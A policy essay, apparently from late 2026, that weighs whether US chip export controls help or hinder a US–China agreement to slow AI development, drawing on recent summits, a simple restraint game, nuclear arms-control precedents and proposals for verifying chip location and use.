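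Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the controls. Trump, who relies heavily on his personal relationship with Xi, replaced Biden, who had worked through formal diplomacy. Tariffs rose steeply and then fell. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that military and trade talks continued alongside the agreement on AI in September, so progress on those subjects may have helped. Taiwan, however, was a source of strain. In December 2025 Washington approved about $11 billion of arms sales to the island, and China held large military exercises around it.

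AI itself had also become more alarming. The Center for American Progress thought the summer's incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had made leaders on both sides more willing to talk. The incidents would have had that effect regardless of the chip rules.

The tightening in November 2026 is a slightly better test because it seems to have had a domestic cause. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy around Huang had driven the new rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Huang had resigned over an affair with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. If the rule came from a scandal and not from a general decline in relations, its own effect on relations is easier to see.

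In the short run, the rule did little to worsen relations. Xi went to the airport to greet Trump, something Chinese leaders had almost never done for a visitor in nearly five decades. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called their meeting the "friendliest, most positive" of the year, though he did not expect it to change the rivalry between the two countries. If Garcia Herrero is right, Xi was warm partly because he wanted Trump to stop further controls. In that case, the rule made the summit friendlier but did not make China more willing to limit its AI.

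This is only one case, and China has had little time to react. The spying allegations may have affected relations separately from the chip rule.

### What stronger evidence would look like

Beijing has sometimes publicly given its reasons for breaking off talks. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It does not seem to have suspended AI talks over chips. If it cancelled a scheduled AI meeting and blamed a new chip rule, coordination advocates would have much better evidence that the controls harm talks than press conferences can provide.

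Comparing AI talks with US–China talks on drugs, trade and military safety would also help show whether the controls did harm. If all the talks stalled after a new chip rule, the rule might have harmed relations in general, or something else might have gone wrong at the same time. If only the AI talks stalled, and did so after several chip rules, the controls would be the most likely cause.

Negotiators could supply evidence that public statements leave out. The most useful would be a record of China offering to accept a specific limit on its AI, such as inspections of its largest data centres, if the United States relaxed a specific control. Even then, Chinese officials might be using the controls as an excuse to refuse a limit they didn't want anyway. The United States could test this by offering a small, reversible relaxation and seeing whether China kept its side of the deal.

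More evidence may come in January 2027, when the trade truce expires on the 10th and the suspension of the minerals ban expires on the 27th. If China lets the ban return and cites the chip rule as its reason, the damage to relations will be clearer. It would matter more for AI safety if China also refused to set up the incident channel, which would benefit China too.

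## Whether a lead helps or hinders an agreement

The AI agreements Washington and Beijing have reached so far required little of either government, but a deal to slow AI down would require major concessions from both. People who want such a deal disagree about when China would be most likely to sign it. Anthropic expects engagement to work best while the United States is far ahead. Many coordination advocates expect a long lead to make a deal harder to reach, either because China would refuse terms that keep it behind or because Americans would see no reason to stop.

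### Far ahead or neck and neck

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was a reason for the two countries to cooperate, though many Americans took it as a reason to race harder. They imagined a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the beginning, has good reason to run. But if both runners start at the beginning, they would do better to call the race off.

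Goldstein and Salib also consider the objection that in AI, unlike in a footrace, a bigger lead may bring a bigger prize. A country whose AI is 5 per cent better might gain an extra 5 per cent of world output, while one whose AI is 10 per cent better might gain 20 per cent. They think this strengthens their case, because the country in front gains most from each further step, while two level rivals each gain little from a small step that the other can match.

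This reasoning is awkward for Anthropic because it implies that a government with a long lead has the least reason to stop. But in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed that competitors in their model try harder as the gap between them shrinks. If that holds for AI, a truce between equals would save both countries more effort, but each would also be more tempted to break it.

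Instead of chip controls, Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, and with profits and control split equally. If it stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, and neither would have to fear a sudden leap by the other. But to stay there it would have to outpace OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it would not slow AI down.

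By October 2026, Goldstein and Salib (2026) were willing to apply pressure. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to win a mutual deal. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests a swap in which Washington stops holding China back and both countries slow down.

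Chip controls are the obvious way to throttle China's AI development, so this proposal overlaps with what Anthropic wants, but it differs in what China would get for agreeing. Anthropic has not offered to relax the controls in return for an agreement, and the proposal works only if Washington would do so. Thomas Schelling, the economist who studied nuclear bargaining, pointed out that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step is useless unless that person believes he will be safe if he stops. Beijing would likewise have to believe both that refusing would bring tighter restrictions and that agreeing would end them.

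The word "permanently" also matters, because a treaty that froze both countries' models at their present level would preserve the American lead for as long as it was in force. Setting the same ceiling for both countries would avoid this, since American developers would stop there and Chinese developers could catch up. But the longer the American lead, the more the United States would give up by accepting such a ceiling, and the harder it would be to win domestic support for it.

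### Leverage and trust

Defenders of the controls compare them to weapons in arms-control talks, which a country should give up as part of a treaty rather than beforehand. If China could buy all the chips it wanted before signing an agreement, it would be well placed to race and would have little reason to sign. Some defenders add that the controls have already damaged diplomatic relations, so lifting them now would give up leverage without restoring trust.

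Their critics answer that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and that trust is scarcer. The United States has plenty of other ways to put pressure on China, but Beijing has little reason to believe that Americans would keep a bargain. The Biden administration did not impose the controls to obtain a joint slowdown, and Trump has rejected a slowdown, so the controls hardly look like an opening offer in a negotiation. The critics accept that lifting them would not fully restore trust, but think it would do more for trust than keeping them. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, yet by 2000 ties had recovered enough for Congress to approve permanent normal trade relations with China.

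The critics are more convincing about trust than about leverage. Washington has less leverage to spare than they suppose, because China can put pressure on the United States in return. Chan told NDTV that the American AI boom depends on many Chinese data-centre components, and that manufacturers also need Chinese rare earths for missiles and drones.

Mistrust is common on both sides. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, told the Global Times that no American company would really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026)). In Washington, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Alvin Wang Graylin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls the belief that China would carry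 on regardless "complete BS". These claims are untested, because neither government has yet slowed its developers down to see how the other would respond.

The Center for American Progress doubts that the two governments need to trust each other. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the think tank suspects that Beijing worries most about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. China might therefore want American restraint for selfish reasons. But before restraining its own developers, it would still need some confidence that Americans would hold back.

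Sebastian Mallaby, a writer on economics and technology, supported the controls in 2022 but now doubts them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he argues that Washington might have recruited China to help keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states, and that it lost this chance when it cut off China's chips. McGuire, who worked on the policy in the Biden White House, replies that officials considered a partnership but did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. He thinks managing AI jointly with China would be much riskier than a large American lead. Washington never tried Mallaby's alternative and made China no such offer in 2022, so it is impossible to know who is right.

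### A game of restraint

A small game shows how leverage and trust can pull against each other. Each country either restrains its AI development or races. The scores are invented, and each country prefers higher ones:

| A country's own choice | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best, scoring it 4, because they fear losing control of AI. The worst outcome for either, scored 0, is to restrain itself while the other races. Racing scores 3 if the other country restrains itself and 2 if it races too. If a country thinks the other will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint scores 4*p* on average, and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

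Chip controls make an all-out race less attractive to China, which is the leverage Anthropic stresses. If they cut China's score from mutual racing to 1, racing averages 1 + 2*p* and China's threshold falls to 1/2. A Chinese government that put the chance of American restraint at 60 per cent would race without the controls but hold back with them.

Coordination advocates stress the controls' effect on *p*, Beijing's estimate of the probability that the US will show restraint. If Beijing takes the controls as proof that Washington wants to dominate, *p* might drop from 60 to 45 per cent. That is below even the lower threshold, so China would still race.

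The lead also changes the American calculation. Suppose it raises the US score from racing alone to 4.5, because a country far ahead can hope to win outright. Racing now averages 2 + 2.5*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* average for restraint at every possible *p*. The United States, like Goldstein and Salib's runner half a mile from the finish, never prefers restraint, and a Chinese government that understands this won't restrain itself either.

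A lead can make racing more tempting, but it can also make restraint safer. If the United States were so far ahead that it could hold back alone for a while and still score 1, its original threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Amodei's argument for a buffer relies on this effect, and ChinaTalk's finding that American developers could slow down and keep much of their lead supports it. So whether a lead makes Washington more willing to stop depends on whether officials see it mainly as protection or as a chance to win.

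The terms of the deal can matter more than either. Mutual restraint might freeze China in second place, and China might score that at 2.5 instead of 4. It would then do better by racing whatever the United States did, even after the controls had cut its score from mutual racing to 1. Pressure could make such a deal work only if it also made racing alone much less rewarding for China. The same is true if Chhabra was right to tell the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" and not coexistence, because such a government would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint however much it trusted Washington.

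In this game, a shared scare works better than pressure. Suppose both governments come to see AI as more dangerous and score every outcome in which anyone races 1 point lower. Each country's original threshold falls to 1/2, with no loss of trust. The controls achieved the same reduction only for China, and they reduced trust. Even a United States that had scored racing alone at 4.5 would now restrain itself if it thought China was at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. This supports Amodei's advice that people who wanted a pause should find a truly convincing demonstration of the danger.

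The scores are only illustrations, and the game leaves out a great deal. It has each government choose once, but real governments can slow down a little, watch the other side and respond. Companies do the racing, other countries might join in, and leaders may disagree with their own citizens. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll which found that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. The most doubtful assumption is that both governments already prefer mutual restraint to winning, since Trump has said nothing to suggest that he does.

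### What the nuclear precedents suggest

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear energy to the United Nations. An international authority would control every dangerous stage of production, from uranium mining onwards. Its inspectors would look for violations, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

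The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, in the SALT I agreements. By then the Soviet Union had about 1,600 long-range land-based missiles to America's 1,054, although the Americans had more warheads and bombers. Neither was clearly ahead when they agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers for five years and to limit their missile defences.

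The contrast fits Goldstein and Salib's premise. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs until a late stage, and Stalin refused. Washington would be making a similar offer if it asked China to stop now while Americans kept the better models and most of the chips.

But other things besides parity had changed by 1972. Stalin was already building a bomb in 1946 and might have refused any terms. Nobody could then check what was happening inside the Soviet Union without going there, whereas SALT I relied on satellites that could count missile silos. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened both governments. In 1963 they set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, although the United States still had several times as many warheads. McGuire adds that the two countries quietly cooperated on permissive action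 links, locks that prevent anyone without a code from arming a weapon. A country can evidently want its rival's weapons to be secure long before the two are equal. Parity seems to matter more for agreements that limit a country's strength, as pacing would.

States sometimes accept second place. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. It resented the ratio, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was no longer bound by the treaty by the end of 1936. China might also accept an unequal deal for a time. If safety researchers need only an extra year or two, as Amodei suggests, a deal that later collapsed could still be worth making.

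American enthusiasm for Cold War precedents may put Beijing off. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire similarly says that the Chinese see arms control as something the United States did to the Soviet Union to make it lose the Cold War. If that view is common in Beijing, officials there could see even a treaty between equals as an attempt to weaken China.

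### Counting chips

Chips are the closest thing in AI to missile silos because inspectors could count them as they leave the factory, as under MIRI's draft treaty, and then check that they are where their owners say they are.

One way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and returns it. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since network delays could also explain it, and someone who extracted the key could fake the reply. If the Chip Security Act passes, inspectors might be able to use the tracking mechanism it requires.

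Inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare the fingerprints with the owner's account of its training runs. If one chip in a hundred had taken part in a secret run, a check of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

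This only works for chips that inspectors know about. Smuggled chips are missing from their true owners' records, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count Huawei's chips. Chip controls make verification harder by giving Chinese companies a reason to smuggle chips and to buy them at home, but controls on chipmaking machines make it easier by keeping China's own production small. Huawei's output is about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so a secret programme that used only Huawei's chips might need about 14 months to catch up with American developers who had stopped. That would give inspectors time to find it, though the programme would catch up sooner if it also used smuggled chips.

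Rented chips may be the easiest to monitor, because a data-centre operator knows how much computing each customer uses. Mallaby points out, though, that Chinese customers could rent through front companies. If the November rule drives Chinese developers from rented chips to Huawei's, it will limit their compute but also make what remains harder for outsiders to monitor.

Goldstein and Salib point out that inspectors would have to know about only the most powerful models, which need large and conspicuous data centres. They cite New START, the 2010 treaty under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the year after it invaded Ukraine. The example shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but that a quarrel over something else can end them.

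Good inspections can make up for a lack of trust. In the game above, suppose that each country has a 60 per cent chance of catching the other cheating early enough to race as well. Racing alone then averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, and restraining alone averages 1.2 instead of 0. The original threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3. If the United States scores undetected racing at 4.5, its threshold is 4/9. Inspections therefore help more than the controls did in the same game, and they can make restraint worthwhile again for a leader tempted to race. Controls that push many more chips out of inspectors' sight could harm the prospects of a deal as much as the loss of trust.

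### What lifting the controls could buy

Washington has traded away export controls before, but in exchange for minerals rather than limits on AI. In trade talks in May and June 2025, Beijing linked its rare-earth controls to American restrictions, including those on the H20 chip, according to RANE (2025), a risk-intelligence firm. Beijing insisted that any trade deal cover high-bandwidth memory and demanded an end to new controls on chip-design software. Washington lifted the software controls in July, after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. That autumn, new Chinese limits on rare earths forced Washington to delay another major expansion of its controls, according to The Wire China (2025). China will evidently make concessions to get controls lifted, but it can offer minerals, which American manufacturers need more urgently than Washington wants a slowdown in AI.

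The H200 decision shows that a concession made without conditions may achieve little. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the United States had offered China the chips "while getting little in return", and that China did not even want them. Trump got a share of the revenue for the US government but did not ask China to limit its AI.

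It is unclear how much Beijing would now concede for looser chip controls. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the controls did not come up at the May 2026 summit. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that easing them was no longer a top priority for Beijing, because the controls push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. But Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* described looser controls as China's clearest request before the September summit, and said China had separately sought relief on high-bandwidth memory.

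Both accounts could be right if Beijing cares less about finished Nvidia chips than about what it needs to make its own. In that case the most valuable concessions are also the hardest to take back. An American president can stop the sale of chips, and those already delivered become obsolete within a few years. But a chipmaking machine keeps producing chips, and engineers learn from it. Memory falls in between, because chipmakers use it up but can also stockpile it. Washington could release memory in quarterly instalments, each on the condition that inspectors had visited China's largest data centres in the previous quarter.

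Such a trade is also possible only if the president can lift the controls. He can relax the current rules on his own, but Congress may soon write stricter ones into law, and GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that the incoming Democratic majorities will take a firmer line. Controls set by law are a more credible threat, but the president can't offer to lift them in return for a slowdown.

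In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly. They consider a middle path more likely. For an AI agreement, that path could have the drawbacks of both, because the controls could be strict enough to anger Beijing but too leaky to put much pressure on it, and have no stated conditions for ending them.
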